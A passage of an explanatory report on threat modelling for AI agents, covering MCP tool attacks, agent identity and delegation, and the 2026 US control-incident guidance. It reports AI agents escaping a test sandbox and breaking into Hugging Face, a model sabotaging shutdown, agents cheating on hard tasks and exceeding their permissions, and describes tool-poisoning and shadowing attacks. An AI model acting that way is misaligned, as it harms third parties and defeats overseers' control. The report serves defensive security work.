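### Three attacks that ordinary checks miss

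Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named attacks through misleading tool descriptions *tool poisoning*. The description contains an instruction to the model unrelated to explaining the tool, such as to copy private data into one of the tool's input fields. Whoever runs the server receives the inputs, so the data leaves in what looks like a normal call. A tool description is usually in the context from the start of every task, whereas a hostile email has to turn up in a search before it can influence the assistant. The tool description also appears in the same place as the descriptions of the developer's own tools, so the model has more reason to trust it.

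In a *rug pull*, the tool changes after the user has approved it. Willison quotes Elena Cross's example of a tool that looks safe on day 1 and is redirecting the user's access keys by day 7. The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change and recommends that servers which support change notices send one, but a malicious operator can leave it out. An operator who hosts the tool can change its code without the user downloading anything. Someone else could also make the change after buying the operator's business, breaking into it or registering its lapsed web address. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX, a security vendor, found expired domains among 15,465 listed servers.

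The third attack, *tool shadowing*, uses one tool's description to influence how the model uses another. The model reads all the tool descriptions in one context, so a dictionary tool's description could include an instruction about how to address outgoing mail. The model might follow that instruction when it uses the mail tool, even if it never calls the dictionary tool. A reviewer who checked only the dictionary tool's permissions would find nothing of concern. The model could also confuse two tools without any attack, because two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that hosts add a server identifier to each tool's name, but warns against using the name a server gives itself, since two servers may share it.

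### A census of 21,643 servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examines how common such problems are. Kraishan downloaded the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Source code was available for 14,353 of the servers. Kraishan used a scanner to search it for 31 suspicious patterns, then checked a sample of 294 flagged findings and 120 unflagged files by hand.

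Only 56% of the findings in the sample were real, so Kraishan multiplied the share of servers flagged for each weakness by the fraction of its checked findings that were real. The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting network connections without proper authentication, and 30 of the 42 such findings he checked were real, which gives 9.57% × 30/42 ≈ 6.8%. For flaws that let an attacker run commands, the correction reduced the share from 1.06% to 0.18%. Overall, about 7.6% of servers probably had a serious weakness, compared with 11.1% before correction.

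Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found them in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Kraishan suspects that differences between such studies partly reflect how their scanners work. His software recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. If those are treated as the sample, the true share could still be as high as about 0.09%, three times his own upper limit. His scanner's patterns would also miss disguised instructions. Crude poisoning does seem to be rare in the registry, but subtle poisoning could be more common and still unmeasured.

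Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their registry description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so at least once without a change of identifier. Many of these changes were probably harmless wording edits. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine migration from a takeover. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the text the model reads can change without leaving a trace there.

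Unlike the registry study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested running servers. It found that 91.8% of the 414 servers it tested on the public internet in July 2026 lacked OAuth, a common standard for authorising access. Some of these may have been public on purpose. Of the 640 servers Padilla confirmed, 41.6% disappeared between measurements three days apart, so a list of approved addresses can go out of date within a week.

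### What the usual defences cover

| Defence | Harmful code | Misleading description | Change after approval | Text that steers another tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps the code as it was, good or bad | Keeps a local tool's text as it was | Works for local tools if the pin covers every dependency | Little effect |
| Reviewed directory | Reviewers can catch it | Reviewers can catch it if they read the text | Works only if they review every update | Weak, since they usually see one tool at a time |
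| Signed description | No effect | Identifies the author | Exposes changes by anyone but the signer | Identifies the author |
| Sandbox | Limits what the code can reach | No effect | Limits what new code can reach | No effect |

Pinning a server means fixing the exact version that a computer installs, but this may not fix the versions of its supporting packages. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had pinned on an administrator's workstation. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages because the launcher fixed the server's own version but fetched those packages afresh. Corelight found the same problem in the recommended installations of 23 of the 35 servers it reviewed.

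It then froze five servers completely, and all 457 starts over the next two weeks used the same packages as on the first day. One of the frozen servers had 40 packages older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, some of them important for security. Someone must therefore decide when to update pinned packages. That person also depends on a maintainer who still publishes fixes, but Zorz (2026) found in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data.

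Only the company that operates a hosted tool can pin its code. The MCP host can still save the tool's descriptions and network address, and ask for approval again if either changes. This would catch a rewritten description but not a server that starts returning hostile text in its results.

Review works best when it covers each update. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, pins every server in its catalogue to a specific version of its source code. Two AI reviewers check each proposed change, and people make the final decision. The AI reviewers are agents reading untrusted text, so an attacker could try to hijack them too.

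A signature would have exposed postmark-mcp only to a user who expected Postmark's signature, since phanpak could have signed version 1.0.16 himself. A sandbox might have kept the cryptocurrency malware away from the rest of the computer, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because a mail tool needs access to the mail service and the blind copies were sent through that service.

Tool shadowing is the hardest of these attacks to stop by checking tools individually. Even CaMeL, the design from the previous section, is exposed to it. CaMeL plans an agent's steps before reading any data, but it shows tool descriptions to its trusted planning model, so a poisoned description could corrupt the plan. A team can keep tools from different operators out of the same session, or have the harness block dangerous combinations of tools. Some developers want servers to label each tool by whether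 it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. A March post on the project's blog discusses such proposals (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host would still need someone other than the server's operator to confirm the labels.

### Open registries and curated lists

Anthropic argues for community standards over "proprietary gatekeeping", partly because it fears that a few companies could otherwise control which tools agents can use. Under an open standard, a small firm can connect an unusual accounting program to its agent without waiting for a large vendor to approve it. Openness also helps defenders. Koi could inspect postmark-mcp because npm is public, and Kraishan could study thousands of servers because their developers had published the code.

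Advocates of curation can reply that most users have no good way to judge a tool. In Kraishan's data, a server's popularity on GitHub barely correlated with the number of weaknesses found in it. Users might also lose little from a shorter list, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. But the registry gained an average of over 200 version records a day in its first year, far more than a central team could read carefully.

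The two positions are partly compatible. Anthropic itself calls curation the main defence today, and a company can use an open protocol while allowing its staff only the tools on its own list. Bishop Fox, a security testing company, recommends such an internal registry, with a new review before each update. The case for this list seems strong when an agent can send mail or move money, but a developer experimenting with public data in a sandbox needs far fewer restrictions.

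### What to record about each tool

A company that keeps its own list needs a record for every tool on it, which will also help with the AI RMF's outcomes on third-party risk. Suppose the office assistant gets a room-booking tool that an outside firm hosts. Its entry in the threat model could look like this:

| Field | What the team records | Entry for the room-booking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Who publishes the tool, who runs it, and how the team confirmed this | The booking firm runs it; its official website links to this address |
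| Reach | What the code can access, and which other tools share its context | Calendar and the names of attendees; shares a context with mail and file search |
| How it can change | Who can alter the code, the descriptions and the address, and what the host would notice | The firm can change the code unseen; the host compares descriptions and address at each start |
| Next review | A date, and the events that bring it forward | Every six months, or after a changed description or address, a new owner, a breach, or a new tool in the same agent |

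The last of those events is easy to forget, but a new tool can change how the model uses the existing ones, so earlier approvals may no longer hold. Ten tools make 45 pairs to consider and twenty make 190, which is a good reason to give each agent only the tools its job requires.

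## Acting with a user's authority: NIST's agent identity project

A company can vet every tool on its list and still give the agent that calls them too much authority. The office assistant opens files and sends mail as the employee, so other systems let it do whatever she is allowed to do. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an account of an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

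Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had its own permission to write to the directory where it was installed, because it kept usage statistics there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

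The operating system had applied its rules correctly. The compiler held permissions from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name, which they could do only if they had access to that file themselves.

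An agent that runs under a user's account has the same problem as the compiler. A stranger who emails the employee can't open the payroll file, but her assistant can, because the file server checks only the account. The agent's problem is worse because it can pick up a harmful request from any text in its context, while the compiler took the misleading file name from a single input field. Kalyanasundaram (2026) cites a demonstration from May 2025 in which researchers posted a malicious issue (a public problem report) on the code-hosting site GitHub that hijacked a user's assistant and made it leak data from the user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the agent, rather than a coding flaw.

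Capabilities would help less here than at Tymshare. The employee could give the assistant access to only three files, but the assistant would still decide which file to use for which request, and it can't reliably tell her requests from a stranger's. But the company can limit the assistant's total authority for each task and record how the assistant uses it.

### Impersonation and delegation

Under *impersonation*, the agent uses the employee's password, session or key, and other systems treat it as her. Under *delegation*, the agent has its own identity and a limited permission to act for her. If the agent sends a contract to the wrong supplier, the log under impersonation shows that the employee sent it, while the log under delegation shows that the agent sent it on her behalf and which permission it used.

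The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing threat to agents today. The foundation maintains widely used login standards, and its threat-modelling group wrote the submission. Members of the group described private equity firms whose AI assistants log in as partners to examine takeover targets, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is, though NIST also describes it as common.

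Impersonation weakens other controls besides the log. Software that detects break-ins relies on each account belonging to one person with fairly regular habits. An assistant that opens 400 files in a minute may set off an alarm. If the security team then raises the threshold to stop the alarms, an intruder who copies 400 files may go unnoticed. Stopping a misbehaving agent is also awkward, because the company has to cancel the employee's credentials, which locks her out too. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to be able to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the person's account.

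Delegation lets the company give the assistant fewer permissions than the employee has, so a hijacker gains less. It doesn't prevent hijacking, because a hostile email can mislead an assistant just as easily when it has its own identity.

### NIST's proposal and the standards behind it

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products. In February 2026 it published a concept paper for a project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes applying existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to particular users, log their actions and track where their data came from. One suggested use case, in which agents manage calendars and work on policy documents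 for staff, is close to the office assistant.

Much of the paper consists of questions for the public. One concerns *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask who may see an answer an agent has compiled from several sources, because the combination can be more sensitive than any single source.

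The project concentrates on agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outsiders for later. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so the version of Copilot that EchoLeak exploited would probably fall outside it.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST then began a series of blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future* (NIST, 27 August 2026), criticises five habits: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. It argues that identity specialists have fought most of these problems for decades. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 27 October 2026), covers design principles.

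The project is still at an early stage. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more, but lists a draft project description as a future step. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide based on a working example in its laboratories. Until the guide appears, companies have NIST's list of candidate standards but no tested design that combines them.

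Three of those standards do most of the work in a delegation:

- *SPIFFE* gives a running program its own cryptographic identity. The assistant can use it to prove which program it is without storing a password.
- *OpenID Connect* tells an application which person has logged in.
- *OAuth 2.0* lets that person give an application limited access without revealing a password.

With OAuth, the assistant sends the employee to the company's *authorisation server*, where she logs in and approves the permissions the assistant requested. The server then issues an *access token*, a digital pass that the assistant presents with each request to, say, the calendar service. A well-designed token names the service that may accept it, lists what the assistant may do there, and expires soon.

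Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has them. The OpenID Foundation reports production systems that keep tokens valid for four months and recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent tasks. Shorter lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen token. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Neither measure stops a hijacked assistant from misusing a valid token, because the assistant has the key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

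It is less clear what should count as the same agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving agents short-lived identities tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking those facts at every critical operation. This would detect altered code but not an agent hijacked by a hostile email, since its code and model would be unchanged. The OpenID Foundation would include an agent's standing instructions in its identity, because two agents with the same model and different instructions can behave very differently. An identity that included those instructions would still not cover the contents of an email the agent reads.

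### An order that passes through two agents

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to order sample boxes from the packaging supplier for up to $400. The assistant passes the job to a purchasing agent, which chooses the boxes and calls a payment service. The employee herself may approve orders of up to $5,000. A sensible division of authority would look like this:

| Party | Authority for this order | What it cannot do |
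|---|---|---|
| Employee | Spend up to $5,000 with approved suppliers | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Office assistant | Read the supplier's messages; commit up to $400 to this supplier | Order from anyone else |
| Purchasing agent | Commit up to $400 to this supplier, for sample boxes only | Read the employee's mail |
| Payment service | Pay the $372 invoice once, to the supplier's registered account | Charge the company again or pay another account |

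Each party can do less than the one before it. Identity specialists call this *attenuation*. The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists it among the features of everyday sharing that online systems don't fully support. Without attenuation, a hijacked purchasing agent could spend $5,000 and read the employee's mail.

The authorisation server or the payment service also has to keep a running total of spending for the whole order. If the assistant splits the job between two purchasing agents and gives each a $400 limit, neither has more authority than the assistant, but together they can spend $800. One agent could also use the same token twice.

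The simplest way to build this chain is for the assistant to forward the employee's token. The purchasing agent then gets every permission in the token, and the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a better method, in which the assistant exchanges its token at the authorisation server for a new one meant for the purchasing agent. The server can give the new token fewer permissions, but the standard doesn't require it to. The new token can also list the earlier agents in the chain, but only for information. A payment service that follows the standard bases its decision on the user and the current agent, so it can't refuse a payment because a poorly secured agent handled the order earlier.

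Ordinary OAuth permissions are also too coarse to express the table's limits. They are usually fixed labels, such as "make payments", that don't specify a supplier or an amount. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can express "up to $400 to this supplier" if the authorisation server and the payment service both support it.

In longer chains, the last service may know only which agent called it. The OpenID Foundation gives a four-step example in which the final service has no record of the person who made the request. *Transaction tokens*, a specification still in development, would carry that person's identity along the whole chain and help each step pass on less authority. In March 2026 the foundation noted that few systems had implemented them.

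Delegation is harder when another company runs the purchasing agent, because each company's systems need a reason to trust the other's tokens. The OpenID Foundation argues that tokens are not enough and calls for a shared framework through which organisations can check each other's keys and credentials automatically. Its example is OpenID Federation, its own standard, so it has an interest in seeing such a framework adopted. NIST's August post treats existing standards as the foundation to build on. The two positions are closer than they seem, because existing standards and extensions could probably enforce nearly every limit in the table within one company if somebody configured them carefully. Much more is missing for agents that work between companies, and NCCoE has postponed work on untrusted outside agents.

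Even with perfect attenuation, an attacker can still misuse whatever authority remains. An attacker could send the purchasing agent a message claiming that the supplier has a new bank account. If the token limited only the amount, to $400, the attacker could receive the $400. In the table's design, the payment service looks up the supplier's registered account itself, so the message does not affect where the money goes.

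OAuth assumes that one person grants access to one application, so it doesn't specify which permissions an agent shared by several people should have. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. If the agent can use only the permissions that all twelve share, it may be unable to do much. If it can use any permission that one of them has, it could show the finance director's files to a trainee. The first rule is the safer default, but adding one new member with few permissions might make the agent useless to the team.

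### Human approval and its limits

Companies often make up for loose permissions by having a person approve the agent's actions. NIST warns in the August post that this can lead to *consent fatigue*, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one.

The office assistant could easily cause such fatigue. If it makes 20 tool calls per task and handles 15 tasks a day, a user who must approve every call makes 300 decisions a day. At five seconds each, that takes 25 minutes, and five seconds is hardly enough to read a draft email, let alone compare a bank account number with an earlier invoice. In the Anthropic test described earlier, most developers failed to refuse a dangerous request, even though there was only one per session.

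Older evidence from web browsers is more mixed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. The comparison with agents is loose, because a browser warning interrupts something the user chose to do, while an agent's request concerns a step they may not have known about.

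The OpenID Foundation recommends that people set policies in advance instead of approving each action. The employee, or more likely her company, would decide which kinds of action the assistant may take alone and which need approval, and the authorisation system would enforce those rules regardless of the model's output. If only payments and outside email needed approval, 300 requests a day could fall to a handful. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned series of actions at once. These suit routine orders better than open-ended tasks, where the agent may have to change its plan.

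The remaining requests should reach the employee by a route the assistant doesn't control. A hijacked assistant could describe a payment to a stranger as a payment to the supplier. If it works in her browser session, it might even be able to press the approval button. The payment service could instead have the authorisation server send the payee and the amount straight to her phone. One way to do this is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard for approvals outside the application. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to tie a person's approval to the identity of the agent that asked for it.

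Questions from an agent can also be an attack. MCP lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. This is useful when a request is ambiguous, but a malicious server could ask for her password. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information. The harness could also block requests for passwords and keys, but it would have to recognise them first.

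## Harm without an attacker: the 2026 US incident guidance

So far the harm has mostly come from someone who wanted to cause it, such as the sender of a hostile email or the operator of a dishonest tool. An AI agent can also do damage while trying to do its job, even when nobody has hijacked it, its tools are genuine and it has the permissions the company meant to grant. Anthropic told NIST in a March 2026 filing that the agency's security documents have no category for this kind of harm. The documents cover outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one.

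Anthropic's examples are mundane. In one, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. She means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent follows the arguably more literal reading and deletes every email that meets either. If she has 1,000 emails from last month and 300 from that person, with 40 in both groups, the agent deletes 1,260 emails instead of the 40 she intended.

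In the second example, an agent has no access to email but can edit the calendar, so it passes on a message by writing it in the description of a one-on-one meeting. In the third, an agent can't open the HR system, but works out what employees earn from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It opens only files it has permission to open. In each case the agent pursues the user's goal in a way the user never meant to authorise. People want agents largely because they can find ways to do things that nobody spelled out, so a developer can't simply remove that ability.

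An agent can also corrupt its own memory without an attacker. Anthropic describes agents that save a mistaken inference and later treat it as fact. For example, after one unusual request, the office assistant might note that the packaging supplier always receives the full contract file.

### How large the gap was

Anthropic points out that NIST's AI 100-2, on attacks against machine learning, excludes failures caused by design flaws, and that AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful models, excludes accidental harm to public safety. Both claims fit the short descriptions in NIST's January 2026 request for information, which describes AI 100-2 as a taxonomy of attacks and gives AI 800-1's title as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

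According to Anthropic, an entry in the April 2024 draft of AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In the final version that July, the same entry seems to have covered only how people relate to AI, for example by relying on it too much.

Anthropic's claim about SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, is only partly right. The guide's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". Anthropic says an agent that edits a calendar it is allowed to edit arguably has that authority. But the definition comes from a US law, quoted in full in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, and Anthropic leaves out the law's second part, which also counts a violation of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies"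 as an incident. A company whose policy bars the assistant from pay data could therefore already treat the salary case as an incident.

It might still fail to notice the incident. Anthropic reports that all seven of the guide's sample incidents begin with "an attacker", and that its detection advice focuses on signs such as stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent that reads permitted files with valid credentials would produce none of these signs.

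NIST's January request, issued before Anthropic wrote, listed misaligned behaviour as a security risk. But the request covered only threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the calendar message does not fit well into any of those categories. The AI RMF's definition of risk is not limited to such threats.

NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, in November. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as from attacks, and lists updating SP 800-61 as future work.

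### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA added the missing category in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). *Key Practices* defines a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to define the agent's task or to keep people in control of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

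A footnote distinguishes a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for example if an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes a payment without authorisation. A team that uses this definition has to treat its agent as a possible source of threats as well as something to protect.

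The agencies also define a *near-miss*, an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose the office assistant tries to pay an invoice that nobody asked it to pay, and the harness blocks the call. The team learns that the assistant attempts such payments and that a single check stopped this one.

An agent that follows a hidden instruction falls outside the definition of a control incident, because an attacker directed it. EchoLeak therefore does not qualify, even though Copilot did something its operator never wanted. The agencies also exclude deliberately planted backdoors.

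This exclusion separates problems that need different fixes, but a team can rarely apply it at first. If the assistant sends a confidential contract to the wrong firm, the team can't know whether a hostile email caused it until someone has examined the context. In either case, the first steps are to stop the assistant and save the evidence.

An outsider can also influence an agent without being an adversary. An honest supplier might write "please send us everything you have on the renewal", and the assistant might attach an internal note stating the highest price the company would accept. The supplier is neither the operator nor an attacker, so the disclosure counts as uninstructed. If the disclosure is significant and breaches a policy, it is a control incident.

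Anthropic's examples fit the definition to different degrees:

| Example | Did the agent breach a limit? | Was the action uninstructed? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread deletion request | Only if there was a rule, such as confirming bulk deletions | Partly; the user asked for a deletion, but a smaller one | Probably not |
| Message in a calendar invitation | Yes, if the company withheld email to stop the agent sending messages | Yes | Yes, if the message had serious effects |
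| Inferred salaries | Yes, if the HR restriction was there to protect pay data | Yes, unless the operator asked for the figures | Probably |

The deletion request is the most debatable case. The formal definition depends on limits that the operator set, and an ambiguous sentence from a user is hardly a limit. The guidance also doesn't define "operator", so it is unclear whether an employee's request to a company's assistant counts as an instruction from the operator. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent", and the unwanted deletion of 1,220 extra emails fits that wording.

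The other two examples depend on why the company restricted the agent. If the agent has no email access only because nobody set it up, the calendar message breaches nothing. A threat model can settle such cases in advance by recording the purpose of each restriction. For example, "no access to the HR system, so that the assistant doesn't learn what people earn" settles the salary case, which "no access to the HR system" alone leaves open. Stating the purpose also gives the team a reason to move the offer letters out of shared storage.

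### The ten practices

The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A company with an office assistant could adapt the ten practices like this:

| Stage | Practices in the guidance | A possible version for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
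| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Remove tools it doesn't need; rehearse switching it off |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure monitors | Flag unusual combinations of tool calls; check that it can't edit its own logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the full context; cancel its access tokens |
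| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming activity | Repeat the task on a copy of the mailbox first |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell the supplier whose data it disclosed |

Much of this is ordinary security work, and the agencies link many of the steps to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. More unusually, the guidance tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", an assumption security teams normally make about attackers. The agencies also want developers to look for ways an agent could copy its model or run it unmonitored, and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. They recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls, but that AI be used only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm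 critical systems.

Organisations should also set criteria for judging how severe an incident is. The agencies have deferred further work on severity scores, so two developers could disagree about whether the same event was "significant". Early comparisons of how many control incidents each company has had will therefore be unreliable.

All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government, so the guidance doesn't require private AI developers to report incidents. However, US law requires federal civilian agencies to notify CISA of security incidents involving their systems, even if a contractor runs those systems. If an agency's AI agent causes a control incident that also meets the legal definition of a security incident, the agency must report it.

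### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts public AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. It attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent that had reached internal credentials. Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) reports that the company used its own AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in hours. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its staff had used an open model, GLM 5.2, to help them investigate.

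In its technical report that August, OpenAI explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack. It had isolated the test environment from the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of that environment and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A highly capable, internal-only research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

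The total loss is hard to establish. OpenAI reports an outage in its own infrastructure in early July and names other outside parties whose credentials the agents used. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, but this figure comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' complete records, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million was a demand, so it is a poor estimate of the loss.

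The agencies' distinction between source and target fits this incident well. For Hugging Face, the target, it was a cybersecurity incident with an intruder, which a conventional threat model would cover, while for OpenAI, the source, it was a control incident with no attacker. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only inside the test. The break-in at Hugging Face was outside the task and breached the controls meant to enforce the task's limits.

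*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when it saw models escaping the test environment and let the evaluation continue. Under the October definitions, an escape could already be a control incident, since it defeats a control. If its effects were too small to be significant, it was at least a near-miss. Either label would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to apply the seventh practice, which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI also says the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

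### What the guidance offers outside victims

In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, published on 3 December, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for neglecting the people and companies that an agent harms. The article's summary describes NIST's playbook as leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies do advise developers to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and the eighth practice is to coordinate with those parties. But both measures depend on the developer's cooperation. A victim may not know which company's agent broke in, and therefore which reporting channel to use. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, and it then had to ask for the records that would show what the agents had done and why.

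A victim can still follow ordinary incident response guidance, because they can fix the vulnerability and replace stolen credentials without knowing the intruder's motives. Without the developer's records, it is much harder to find out whether the agents left anything behind or passed data to other agents. An agreed deadline for handing over those records would help, but a deadline in voluntary guidance would not be enforceable. NIST's November bulletin lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users for further work.

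### Whether misalignment is a security threat

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users would reject. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response* that misalignment should be treated as a security problem. He compares a misaligned agent to a disloyal employee and calls it a "synthetic insider threat". Its access is legitimate, so defences against outsiders don't react. It can collect data and credentials through steps that each comply with the rules. An agent that can find its way around a complicated organisation can probably also work out what the organisation monitors.

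Mallah therefore wants companies to treat a steady build-up of credentials, stored data and knowledge of the organisation as a warning sign, even if no single action breaks a rule. He would rely first on conventional code outside the model, because an agent that can deceive people may also deceive a second model that supervises it. Test results partly support his concern. He cites Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs. The test was staged, and newer models have since replaced o3, so the result doesn't show how often an office agent would do anything comparable.

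The events at Hugging Face are stronger evidence, since the agents attacked real systems that nobody had given them as targets. They also support Mallah's more specific warning in March that monitoring agents one at a time can't detect coordination between them. OpenAI later found that in May its test agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways.

OpenAI's change of mind shows the weakness of a purely security-based view. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that security incidents are only one result of this behaviour. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but would not have changed a model's tendency to cheat on hard tasks, which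 could reappear as a falsified test result or a misleading report to a user.

Suspecting the agent can also lead a company to choose the wrong remedy. Containment would have done little for the user who lost 1,260 emails, but a confirmation question or a recycle bin would have solved most of her problem. A company that treats every unexpected step as a sign of disloyalty will also block many useful steps. Anthropic notes that whether a route is resourceful or unwanted often depends on facts the agent can't see.

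Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, worries instead that OpenAI still regards its problem as "mostly prosaic". He complains that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike a separate investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research. If the underlying problem is as serious as he thinks, a company that repairs only its networks and permissions could become overconfident.

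A threat model can include misalignment without settling this dispute. The mail system at the start had an administrator who might delete the archive by mistake, and a backup is useful even if nobody regards her as an attacker. A cap on payments limits the loss whether a stranger misled the assistant, the model pursued a bad goal or it misread the request. The cause does affect how the problem can be fixed, and the company that runs the assistant usually can't retrain its model.

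It can still make bad shortcuts less likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its discussion of the incident. Suppose the employee tells the office assistant to get her a meeting room by noon, and every room is taken. If its instructions accept only a confirmed booking, the assistant may cancel someone else's to get one. Allowing it to report that no room is free gives it an acceptable way to stop.

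## Methods for listing agent threats: OWASP, MAESTRO and STRIDE extensions

Many agent threats became known only when an attacker, a researcher or an agent showed that they were possible. For example, an office assistant might cancel a colleague's booking to get its user a room, a threat that is easy to add to a threat model once somebody has thought of it. Several published methods can help a team find such threats earlier, while it is designing the agent. The methods differ mainly in what they prompt the team to think about. These differences are easiest to see when the methods are applied to the same system, which here is the office assistant, together with its memory, the outside firm's room-booking tool and the purchasing agent.

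### Plain STRIDE

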